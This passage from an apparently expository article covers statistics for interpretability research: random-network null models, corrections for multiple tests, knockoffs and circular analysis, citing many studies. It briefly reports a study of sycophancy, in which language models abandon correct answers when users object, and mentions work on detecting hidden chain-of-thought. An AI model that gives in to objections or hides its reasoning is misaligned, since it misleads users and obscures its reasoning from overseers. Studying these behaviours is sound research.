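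The failures in the equivalence test are more reliable, since they come from rejections of the null hypothesis. The circuits scored higher than the full network on 3% to 24% of prompts. But this test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit whose score is 0.001 logits too low on every prompt would fail, and one whose score is 5 logits too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the other half would pass.

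A better design would require the circuit's defenders to show that the gap is small. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit falls 0.46 logits short of the full network. Suppose a researcher would accept a gap of up to 0.5 logits, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. Showing that the true gap is below 0.5, at a significance level of 0.05, would then take about 1,700 prompts. With fewer prompts, the verdict would be "undecided" instead of "pass".

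Some later work follows this principle, such as Asiaee's certificates, which require enough prompts to rule out a mean recovery below the chosen threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends Shi and colleagues' comparison with null models from circuits to probes and other methods.

### Are random networks too easy to beat?

One objection to random networks as null models is that they are too easy to beat. Training changes almost everything about a network, so a trained network should beat a random one on nearly any measure, even if the researcher's explanation is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting this kind of artefact a low bar.

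Random networks are a poor baseline for claims about how a network performs a task, because they can't perform it. On the indirect-object prompts, a random network has a logit difference close to zero on both clean and corrupted prompts. The normalised patching effect divides by the gap between these two values, which is also close to zero, so the comparison is meaningless. Even with a better measure, beating random networks wouldn't help to decide whether a head copies the name or only tracks where the names are, because a random network does neither. The null model should be able to do the task but lack the specific mechanism. Random circuits in the same network are closer to such a model, as is the network with a single block reinitialised.

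The choice of random circuits can also make the comparison too easy. In the docstring network, the random edges in the minimality test had almost no effect, so an edge needed only a tiny effect to exceed theirs. Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of the circuit's edges without affecting its faithfulness.

The objection is much weaker for probes and SAEs, because many findings fail even this easy test. Probes on BERT's layers did no better than probes on random networks at classifying sentiment, and the descriptions of SAE latents were about as good in a random network with 6.9 billion parameters as in the trained one. The test is therefore worth running, and it need not take much computing time. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and for rotations and shuffled labels the researcher can reuse the stored activations.

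A more serious difficulty is that a random network can be too strict a baseline. Random layers pass on real structure from the input, so a finding that also appears in a random network isn't necessarily false. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE on a random transformer might accurately describe that network's simple computation. The part-of-speech probe also detects real information in BERT's early layers. Subtracting a random network's score would remove this information from the result, although a later layer may well use it.

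The right comparison depends on the claim. Showing that a probe can read parts of speech from a layer requires only a comparison with guessing or shuffled labels. Showing that training put the information there requires a comparison with random networks. Neither comparison can show that the network uses the information, which requires an intervention. For example, a probe can read sentiment from the activations of a BERT with random weights, even though the model's output is noise.

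Comparing a probe against a random network is useful even to someone who only wants a spam filter and doesn't care where the information comes from. If the random network works as well as the trained one, the probe is probably relying on individual words, and a simple word count might do the same job without a language model. Both might also fail in the same way when spammers change their vocabulary.

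A trained network can also be compared with more than one kind of random network. Heap and colleagues found that random networks whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights behaved more like the trained network than the untrained checkpoint did, probably because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A researcher who tries several null models and reports only the most convenient one can therefore make the same finding look learned or not. Choosing the null model before seeing the results, or reporting every null model tried, is safer.

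To support a claim about what training on text does, a researcher would need to run the same comparison on all ten seeds of Pythia-160M, because 100 random networks don't make up for having only one trained network.

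## Correcting for thousands of tests

A sweep over GPT-2 small usually tests each of its 144 attention heads or each of its 36,864 neurons. If every null hypothesis were true, testing at 0.05 would give on average about 7 false positives among the heads and about 1,843 among the neurons. Testing each token position separately multiplies the number of tests by the number of positions. The 14-token sentence about Mary and John has 2,016 combinations of head and position, and 516,096 of neuron and position. The researcher can skip the 1,344 head combinations whose effect is zero by construction, but the other 672 would still give about 34 false positives. These averages are the same whether or not the tests are independent. Dependence only affects whether the false positives occur a few at a time or in large clusters.

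### Four corrections on ten p-values

Suppose a researcher tests ten heads and gets p-values of 0.0001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03 and five above 0.2. Without correction, five heads are significant at 0.05.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, so the cutoff is 0.05/10 = 0.005 and two heads remain. The expected number of false positives is then at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$, and the probability of at least one can't exceed that expected number. This holds regardless of how the tests depend on each other. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, in its search for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has appeared before. The correction protects against chance findings, but it doesn't ensure that the score measures the intended property. One of the paper's four candidates turned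 out to attend to everything earlier in the prompt, repeated or not.

*Holm's* procedure also controls the family-wise error rate. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff. The cutoffs can rise because each rejection leaves fewer null hypotheses that could still be true. Holm never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni, but in a large sweep it rarely keeps many more. After 20 rejections among 144 heads, the cutoff has risen from 0.00035 to just 0.00040.

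The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure (BH) controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha r/m$, and rejects the $r$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. If all the null hypotheses were true, about $m \times \alpha r/m = \alpha r$ p-values would fall below that cutoff by chance, or a fraction $\alpha$ of the $r$ rejections. The *Benjamini–Yekutieli* procedure (BY) controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. It follows the same steps as BH but divides $\alpha$ by the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 2.93 for ten tests.

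| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | BH cutoff | BY cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| Heads kept | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

BH keeps every p-value up to the largest one that passes its cutoff, even if some smaller ones fail theirs. If the second p-value were 0.011 instead of 0.004, it would be above its cutoff of 0.010, but BH would still keep it because the fourth one passes.

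BY keeps fewer heads than Bonferroni here, even though Bonferroni gives a stronger guarantee and also works under any dependence. BY's cutoff is more lenient only when the number of rejections exceeds its divisor. That takes at least 6 rejections among 144 heads, where the divisor is 5.6, and at least 12 among 36,864 neurons, where it is 11.1. If a researcher expects only a handful of important units, Bonferroni or Holm is the better choice.

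### The cost in prompts and in random networks

Stricter cutoffs reduce power, and in most sciences this is the main argument against them. In interpretability the researcher can usually make up the loss with more prompts. Suppose a unit has a mean effect of 0.02 logits with a standard deviation of 0.2. The number of prompts needed for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{s^2}{\mu^2}\left(z_{\alpha/2m} + 0.84\right)^2$$

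where $z_{\alpha/2m}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2m$.

| Units tested | Bonferroni cutoff | $z$ | Prompts | Relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 785 | 1 |
| 144 (heads) | 0.00035 | 3.58 | 1,950 | 2.5 |
| 36,864 (neurons) | 0.0000014 | 4.83 | 3,220 | 4.1 |
| 2.3 million (neurons in Llama-3.1-70B) | 0.00000002 | 5.60 | 4,150 | 5.3 |

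The last column grows slowly because the tails of a bell curve shrink quickly. Exact ablation of every neuron on 3,220 prompts takes about 119 million runs. The total is this large mainly because every neuron is tested, which would take 29 million runs even without a correction.

The table assumes that the average effect follows a bell curve even far out in its tails, which is doubtful for SAE latents that rarely activate. A latent active on one prompt in 1,000 would be active on about three of the 3,220 prompts, which is too few to make a p-value of 0.0000014 meaningful.

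Null models take much more computation to scale up. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so passing Bonferroni's cutoff takes at least 2,879 random networks for 144 heads and 737,279 for 36,864 neurons. BH has a similar problem. With 100 random networks and 144 heads, it rejects either at least 29 hypotheses or none, because its cutoff for 28 rejections, $0.05 \times 28/144$, is below the smallest possible p-value, $1/101$.

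Published studies vary in whether they use enough null models to correct for multiple tests. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares sets of heads in a vision-language model with 20 random sets each, so no p-value can be below 1/21, or about 0.048. A Bonferroni correction for just two tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and no result could be significant. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 500 random baselines for eight main tests, and 500 would be enough for 25.

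A Monte Carlo p-value can be exactly zero if one is not added to both its numerator and denominator. It then passes any correction, however many tests there are and however few simulations were run. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026), 138 of the 588 heads in one model had a p-value of zero because they exceeded all 20,000 simulations. Adding the ones raised these p-values to 1/20,001, which is still below the corrected threshold of 0.05/588, and the selected heads stayed the same.

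### Comparing each unit with the largest null result

The *maximum statistic* avoids the need for thousands of null models. Instead of comparing each head with its own null distribution, the researcher records only the largest result among all heads in each null model:

$$M_b = \max_j \left|T_j^{(b)}\right|, \qquad p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \geq |T_j|\}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T_j^{(b)}$ is the result for head $j$ in null model $b$, and $T_j$ is its result in the real network. These p-values need no further correction. A false positive for any head requires the largest null result to exceed the cutoff, which has a probability of at most 0.05. With 19 random networks, a unit whose result exceeds every unit's result in all of them has a p-value of 0.05, whether the units are 144 heads or 36,864 neurons.

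This comparison is also more meaningful, since heads in the same position in two networks don't correspond to each other. The results must be on a comparable scale, for instance as t-statistics. Otherwise the heads with the noisiest effects set the cutoff for the others.

The same method works with prompts as the source of randomness. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, continues patterns like A-B-A made of arbitrary words. The model has 208 heads, and patching gives each head an effect on each pair of prompts. If a head's effects are symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of some of them at random doesn't change their distribution. The test has four steps:

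1. For each pair of prompts, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, flip the signs of all 208 effects together.
2. Average each head's effects over the pairs, and record the largest average.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the cutoff for every head.

Flipping all heads together keeps the correlations between them, so the cutoff depends on how correlated they are. It would be a $z$ of about 3.6 for 144 independent heads, nearly the same as Bonferroni's, and 1.96 for 144 heads that always moved together.

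Wessel found 29 significant heads when the prompt contained ten examples. To get separate evidence that these heads matter as a group, Wessel summed their average outputs, scaled up the result, and added it to prompts with no examples. Accuracy on the A-B-A pattern rose from 1% to 86%. With random vectors of the same length, it was 0.5%.

### When the units depend on each other

Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, and later heads read the output of earlier ones, so their test results are correlated. Bonferroni, Holm and BY remain valid despite this correlation. BH is proven to control the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence, but two-sided tests don't generally meet the dependence condition.

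BH can fail to control the false discovery rate in two-sided tests of correlated, normally distributed results, although statisticians believed otherwise for about twenty years. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) proves this with a counterexample that an OpenAI model found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and a single random factor shifts the true nulls one way and the real effects the other. When the factor is strongly negative, the real effects look larger, so BH relaxes its cutoff, but the true nulls also move further from zero. At a nominal level of 0.01, the false discovery rate exceeds 0.0104.

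An excess of 4% of the nominal level is too small to worry about in practice, though other correlation patterns might produce a larger one. The limit under arbitrary dependence is much higher, at $0.05 \times 5.55 = 0.28$ for 144 tests at the 0.05 level.

In some studies the choice of correction makes almost no difference. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) tests which groups of linked parts in a network's representations influence each other. It compares BH, BY and Bonferroni because the form of the dependence is unknown. The sets of groups selected under different corrections had Jaccard indices of at least 0.927 in all eight analyses, so the rest of the paper uses Bonferroni. One would expect this with plenty of data, since most p-values are then far below or far above every cutoff.

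Ha and colleagues followed attention heads in video-generating models through training and looked for heads that came to focus on a few frames. They had only 27 or 60 measurements per head, one from each saved checkpoint. Switching from BH to BY reduced the number of selected heads from 75 to 33 in one run and from 26 to 20 in another.

Dependence causes a different error when the heads are the sample. A researcher might use a standard t-test to check whether "retrieval heads", which fetch information from far back in a long text, matter more than other heads. The test treats every head as an independent observation. Correcting for multiple comparisons wouldn't fix this, because there is only one test. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) instead shuffles the labels "retrieval" and "non-retrieval" within each layer 10,000 times, so differences between layers can't produce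 a significant result.

### Estimating the null distribution from the units

All these corrections assume that each p-value is right on its own, which a researcher can check when there are thousands of units. If most null hypotheses are true, the bulk of the $z$ values should follow a standard normal curve, with half of them between −0.67 and 0.67. For cases where the bulk has a different centre or width, the statistician Bradley Efron proposed fitting a normal curve to it and using that curve, which he called the *empirical null*, as the null distribution.

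Suppose half of the $z$ values for 36,864 neurons lie between −1.01 and 1.01. The fitted standard deviation is 1.01/0.67 = 1.5. If the values follow a bell curve of that width, about 47 neurons will pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.83 without standing out from the others. Under the empirical null, the cutoff rises to $1.5 \times 4.83 = 7.2$.

In genetics, a wide bulk can be a sign of hidden correlations or other flaws in the data. In a neural network, it can also come from real effects. If the units' true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the width of the bulk is

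$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{1 + \frac{n\tau^2}{s^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $s$ is the standard deviation across prompts. With $\tau = 0.002$ logits and $s = 0.2$, the width is 1.4 with 10,000 prompts and 10 with a million. A neuron with an effect of 0.01 logits then has a $z$ of 50, but only 5 after dividing by the width. That is simply its effect divided by $\tau$, and more prompts won't raise it any further.

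With enough data, the empirical null therefore becomes a test of whether a unit is an outlier among the units, which is often more useful than testing whether its effect is zero. Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations from the mean head works similarly, although their standard deviation includes the outliers. The empirical null assumes that most units are unimportant, so if half of the heads contributed substantially to a task, it would treat their contributions as background.

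Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, measured the background directly. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 1,600 heads, read hospital records and wrote diagnosis codes such as N18.9. Saha Roy estimated how much each head supported the first letter of each code, using ablation for the most promising heads and gradients for the rest. Saha Roy then repeated the procedure with a random target letter at random places in the model's reasoning, where no code was being chosen. At these places, 309 heads were still significantly positive and 282 significantly negative under BH at 0.05, a total of 37% of all heads.

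Some heads raise or lower the probability of letters everywhere. Their effects are real, so these discoveries aren't false positives in the usual sense, but the effects have nothing to do with choosing a code. Saha Roy subtracted each head's effect at the random places from its effect at the codes. A check comparing one half of the random places with the other half gave no discoveries.

An earlier version of the study failed more badly. It scored each head by how closely its output pointed in a direction chosen beforehand, but every head had a stable alignment with any such direction. This made the p-values wrong, and BH can't correct wrong p-values. In 800 simulations with nothing to find, BH at 0.10 declared discoveries in all 800, when it should have done so in at most about 80.

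### False discovery rates for inputs, latents and documents

An early use of these methods in interpretability tested inputs rather than internal units. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) tested which parts of an image or text a model's prediction depended on. They pointed out that an ordinary test of independence is useless here for the same reason that a test of zero effect is. Their null hypothesis is instead that the output is no more extreme than it would be with a plausible, uninformative substitute in place of the part being tested.

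In one version of their method, the researcher draws many substitutes for each part, calculates Monte Carlo p-values and applies BH. A faster version needs only one substitute per part. In a photograph of two impalas, the faster version selected only the one on the right, while LIME, a popular explanation method, picked the other. Replacing the impala on the right lowered the probability of "impala" from 0.904 to 0.307, whereas replacing the other lowered it only to 0.898.

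The faster version borrows its selection rule from *knockoffs*, which Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied to SAE latents. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same statistical relationships with the other latents as the original, but the researcher generates it without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the originals and the knockoffs together. Each latent gets the score

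$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ are the weights of the original and the knockoff. A latent that adds no information is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The procedure selects all latents with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold for which

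$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq \tau\}} \leq q$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-70M. At a target rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 most active latents scored above the threshold of 0.158. The formula holds only if at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because a latent can also miss the threshold when there is too little data to detect its contribution or when it duplicates another latent. The null hypothesis for knockoffs is that a latent adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other latents provide, so if two latents both respond to "terrible", each may miss the threshold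 even though both track sentiment closely. The 512 latents are also the most active 1.6% of the SAE, so even a correct percentage wouldn't apply to the rest.

The paper also suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. A false discovery rate of 10% does not guarantee this, because the rate is an average over repetitions of the study. A procedure that gave a perfect list nine times out of ten and a completely false one the tenth time would have a rate of 10%. Knockoffs are generated randomly, and Enkhbayar used a single seed, so another seed would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

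Even the average depends on the knockoffs being good imitations: swapping a latent with its knockoff must make no statistical difference. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs with a formula that is exact for normally distributed data, but SAE latents are far from normal. The latent with the third-highest score, for example, was active on only 5.2% of the inputs and zero on the rest. Its knockoff includes continuous random noise and is practically never zero, so the two are easy to tell apart. This makes it hard to say how far the true rate is from 10%. A simulation with realistic latents and artificial labels would help estimate the gap, because the right answer would be known.

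Enkhbayar acknowledges that an association with the labels doesn't show that the network uses a latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured this gap in four combinations of model and SAE. They selected latents with an association-based method and a BH correction, then ablated them one at a time. A linear prediction from the association got the direction of the effect right in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for a prediction from the gradient. The linear prediction's accuracy was probably low partly because it used only the last token position, so it predicted no change for latents inactive there.

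In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent with the strongest association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on it. The correction can limit how many associations are due to chance, but it can't show whether a latent affects the model's output.

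This objection doesn't apply when the SAE is only a measuring instrument. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, used latents to find differences between documents. In one application, 1,033 survey respondents had read one of two versions of a tweet about police funding and explained in their own words why its author had joined a campaign. Carlson ran the answers through Gemma 2 2B and tested whether each of 12,005 latents was active more often in one group than in the other. Carlson's claims are about what people wrote, so it doesn't matter whether the network uses the latents.

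Controlling the family-wise error rate gave only two discoveries, both latents that respond to mentions of articles. Carlson therefore controlled the probability of at least five false positives, using a version of the maximum statistic to set the cutoff. Each of 10,000 repetitions multiplied every respondent's deviation from the average by a random number, recalculated all 12,005 statistics, and recorded the fifth largest instead of the largest. This gave 11 discoveries. The probability that five or more of them are false is below 5%, but four could still be false, which is 36% of the list.

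Carlson's method preserves the correlations between latents, and how much this helps depends on $k$. To guard against a single false positive ($k = 1$), plain Bonferroni, with a cutoff of $t \approx 4.60$, would have found the same two latents. To guard against five ($k = 5$), a Bonferroni-style cutoff of $5 \times 0.05/12{,}005$ gives the same guarantee as Carlson's method but would have kept only three latents instead of 11. The 11 latents represent fewer than 11 separate findings, because most of them respond to mentions of articles or to arguments about defunding the police.

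### Which tests form one family?

Every correction depends on $m$, and researchers have to decide which tests to count. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, show how much this can matter. They studied *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Their test prompts include an instruction about the format of the answer. Moving it from the user's objection to the original question made one model give in more often, by 19.0 percentage points, and another less often, by 7.8 points. The difference between the models had a p-value of 0.0059. They applied Holm's procedure to three families:

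| Family | Tests | Rank of this p-value | Holm cutoff | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 4 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| All comparisons in this experiment | 13 | 2 | 0.0042 | No |
| All comparisons in the paper | 41 | 18 | 0.0021 | No |

Gupta and colleagues prefer the family of six tests. They argue that the larger families count replications and control conditions as new claims, so a careful study with many checks would face a stricter cutoff than a careless one. The argument is good, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the family before seeing the results, because whether the result is significant depends on which tests they exclude. The result is moderately robust. It would remain significant if five more tests with larger p-values were added to the family, but not if six were.

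More data would settle the matter better than an argument about which tests belong in the same family. The comparison used only 36 questions. If the difference stayed as large as estimated, about 50 questions would bring the p-value below 0.05/41, the Bonferroni cutoff that corrects for all 41 comparisons in the paper.

A family of tests should include at least every test from which the researcher selected the reported results. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies BH to its 30 headline results, and all 30 survive. The paper calls this a "weak sieve" and puts more weight on corrections within each experiment. The sieve is weak because BH at 0.05 cannot remove anything from a list of results whose p-values are all already at most 0.05. The largest p-value on such a list meets BH's last cutoff, $0.05 \times 30/30$, so BH keeps the whole list.

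For a sweep over units, the family of tests includes every unit the researcher searched, even if the paper discusses only five of them. Running separate sweeps for separate tasks is less of a problem when controlling the false discovery rate, because if about 5% of each list is false, about 5% of the combined list is false too. The family-wise error rate accumulates across sweeps. Three independent sweeps, each controlled at 0.05, together have a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

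The family of tests can also include choices about the analysis. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four heads that matter for several tasks are all among the top 38 of 192 heads on a copying score, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.0013. But the analysis could have used two other scores or a cutoff other than 38. To correct for this, the paper shuffles the scores 10,000 times and records the best result over all these options each time. This applies the maximum statistic to the researcher's choices, and it raises the p-value to 0.013. A fifth important head ranked only 114th, and counting it gives a probability of 0.006 before any correction for the other options.

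*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests by the claims they support. In its main family of 16 tests, seven results were significant before correction and six remained so after Holm's procedure. The paper adds that adjusting p-values doesn't change what a test is testing. Its models gave one deterministic answer per question, so both the original and adjusted p-values describe variation between questions.

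### False discoveries when no effect is exactly zero

Schmidt objected to correcting tests against zero because they produce almost no false discoveries if almost every unit has some effect. Saha Roy's results come close to this situation. After the subtraction, 429 heads passed BH as supporting the choice of a code's first letter and 546 as opposing it, together 61% of all heads. Yet ablating just eight heads removed 62% of the model's preference for the letter it wrote, so Saha Roy calls sparsity "a question of magnitude".

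The video models of Ha and colleagues show the same pattern. They required a head to pass BH and its attention score, which runs from 0 to 1, to rise by more than 0.1 during training:

| Model and run | Heads | BH alone | Rise above 0.1 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, run A | 448 | 232 | 28 | 16 |
| 760M, run B | 448 | 226 | 69 | 23 |
| 1.03B, run A | 588 | 369 | 153 | 75 |
| 1.03B, run B | 588 | 496 | 44 | 26 |

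BH alone kept between 50% and 84% of the heads, so most of the selection came from the effect-size threshold. Ha and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their p-values are probably too small. They also note that the combined rule has no stated error rate. A head's measured rise can exceed 0.1 by chance when its true rise is smaller, and BH doesn't control this because it tests for a different kind of change. Many heads were close to the threshold, which helps explain why two runs of the same model gave 75 and 26 heads.

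A better definition of a false discovery is a unit that a study declares important although its true effect is below the smallest effect of interest, $\Delta$. All the corrections carry over once the p-values come from minimum-effect tests:

$$z_j = \frac{|\bar{x}_j| - \Delta}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

With a $\Delta$ of 0.05, a head with an observed effect of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.2 needed 171 prompts to pass a single test. With Bonferroni's correction, it needs 569 prompts if 144 heads are tested, and 1,038 if the number of units tested equals the number of neurons in GPT-2 small. A head with an observed effect of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.01 is six standard errors from zero and only one from $\Delta$, so it would pass a rule like Ha and colleagues' but not the test against $\Delta$.

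The corrections are stricter than necessary for this purpose because they assume that the unimportant units have effects right at the boundary. Suppose all 144 heads have a true effect of 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02. An uncorrected minimum-effect test at 0.05 would count a head as important only if its observed effect was above 0.089, about four standard errors above its true effect. The expected number of false discoveries is about 0.005 instead of 7. False discoveries come mostly from units with true effects just below $\Delta$, and mistaking one of those for an important unit does little harm.

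Even when no effect is zero, a test can still get an effect's sign wrong. Suppose a head has a true effect of 0.01 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, and the researcher uses 100 prompts. At a level of 0.05, the test finds a significant positive effect 7.2% of the time and a significant negative one 0.7% of the time, so about 9% of significant results have the wrong sign. With Bonferroni's cutoff for 144 heads, only about 2% of significant results have the wrong sign, but the head is significant in only about one in 900 studies.

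For a unit with a tiny effect, the probability of a significant result with the wrong sign is at most $\alpha/2$. In a sweep over 36,864 neurons at 0.05, there could be up to 922 such errors. A Bonferroni correction limits the probability of making even one to 0.025. Schmidt's objection therefore fails when a study reports the direction of its effects, even if every neuron has an effect.

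## Choosing units and measuring them on the same data

A correction for multiple tests limits how many of the selected units are flukes, but it doesn't make their measured effects accurate. *Circular analysis* means selecting units because their measured effects are large and then reporting those same measurements as their effect sizes. Each measurement is a true mean effect plus sampling error, so picking the largest measurements favours units whose errors happened to be positive.

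Suppose a researcher patches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts, and each head's mean effect has a standard error of 0.05 logits. If no head had any effect and the errors were independent, the head with the largest measured effect would still show about 0.13 logits, because the largest of 144 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.6 on average. The top ten heads would average about 0.095 logits. Together they would seem to account for 0.95 logits, more than a quarter of the network's total of 3.56.

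A correction would reject most of these heads. But for heads with a real effect, it makes the inflation worse. Suppose a head's true mean effect is 0.10 logits, and the researcher reports it only if the measured effect passes a cutoff:

| Cutoff | Chance that the head passes | Average measured effect when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.098 (p = 0.05) | 52% | 0.14 |
| 0.179 (Bonferroni, 144 heads) | 6% | 0.20 |

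With Bonferroni's cutoff, the head passes only when the sampled prompts happen to make its measured effect nearly double the true one. It is correct to conclude that the head has an effect, but the reported effect is twice its true size.

Measuring the selected head again on fresh prompts removes the bias, because the errors on those prompts had no influence on the choice. Testing one head on 100 fresh prompts takes only 100 more patched runs, compared with 14,400 for the sweep. A larger sweep also reduces the bias. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.005, and the largest measured effect among 144 heads with no real effect would be only 0.013 logits. A claim about only the tested prompts has no bias, because the effects on those prompts are measured exactly.

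Neuroscientists named this problem circular analysis. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul and colleagues (2009) surveyed the researchers behind more than 50 articles. More than half said they had selected voxels by their correlation with a trait and then reported the average correlation in those same voxels. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) found at least one circular analysis in 42% of 134 fMRI papers from leading journals. To get fresh data, neuroscientists had to spend more hours scanning or set aside part of a small dataset.

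### Best layers and top examples

Choosing layers can be circular in the same way as choosing heads. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 12 layers, and every probe has a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 test examples, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the best layer would score about 75% if the errors were independent. But the probes share the same test examples, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the best layer would score about 74%. The researcher could then report an inflated accuracy and a "best layer" that is no better than the others.

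With sparse autoencoders, researchers often select the inputs rather than the units. They read the passages that activate a latent most strongly, write a description, and check it against similar passages. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages. The 20 with the highest activations are all about law, but only 300 of the other 980 are. The description "law" then fits every passage the researcher reads but only 32% of the passages on which the latent is active. Testing the description on new text doesn't solve this unless the test passages come from the whole range of activations instead of only the top 20. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also recommends checking recall, which here is how often the latent is active on passages about law.

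### Undisclosed analysis choices

A researcher can also select the analysis. Suppose there are 12 reasonable combinations of metric and corruption method, and a circuit's faithfulness averages 0.80 over them with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best combination would typically give about 0.88, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that there are 11 others.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how far such choices can change a conclusion. The study combined options, all taken from published software, into 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement of which layers matter most and how many components are involved, similar to what a company might file under the EU AI Act. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, 41% attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers, and 28%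 to a few, mostly in late layers. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, or 59.4% when both used the same metric.

Two careful researchers would probably disagree less often. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and these chose the right name about 51% of the time, so most people would have rejected them. Differences in size also explain much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked whether the early, middle or late layers dominated, the disagreement rate was 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. But someone who wanted to report that early layers dominated, or that late ones did, could have found a published setting to support either claim.

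Using new prompts would not have exposed the problem. In this study, the random seed determined which prompts each analysis used, and fixing it lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.09 percentage points.

### How much of a gain survives on new data

Few interpretability papers report the same result on both the data used for selection and new data. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of circuit-finding methods, makes this possible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its separate datasets for finding circuits, tuning the method and testing, plus a private test set that participants never see. The private indirect-object sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test sets.

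One team, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried several ways of turning edge scores into a circuit and chose among them on the validation data. One of the benchmark's metrics averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes and rewards edges that help the network give the right answer. On this metric, the chosen method's gains over the standard method were:

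| Model and task | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.02 | about 0 |

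The average gain almost disappeared on the public test and was gone on the private one. Selection can't be the only reason, because the team compared only a few combinations of methods. The datasets also differ, since even the standard method, which nobody had tuned, scored 2.93 on GPT-2's validation sentences and 2.49 on the public test. Its indirect-object scores were another 26% to 43% lower on the private test, probably in part because of the new names. The table therefore shows how much of a gain can disappear on new data, but not how much of the loss is due to circularity.

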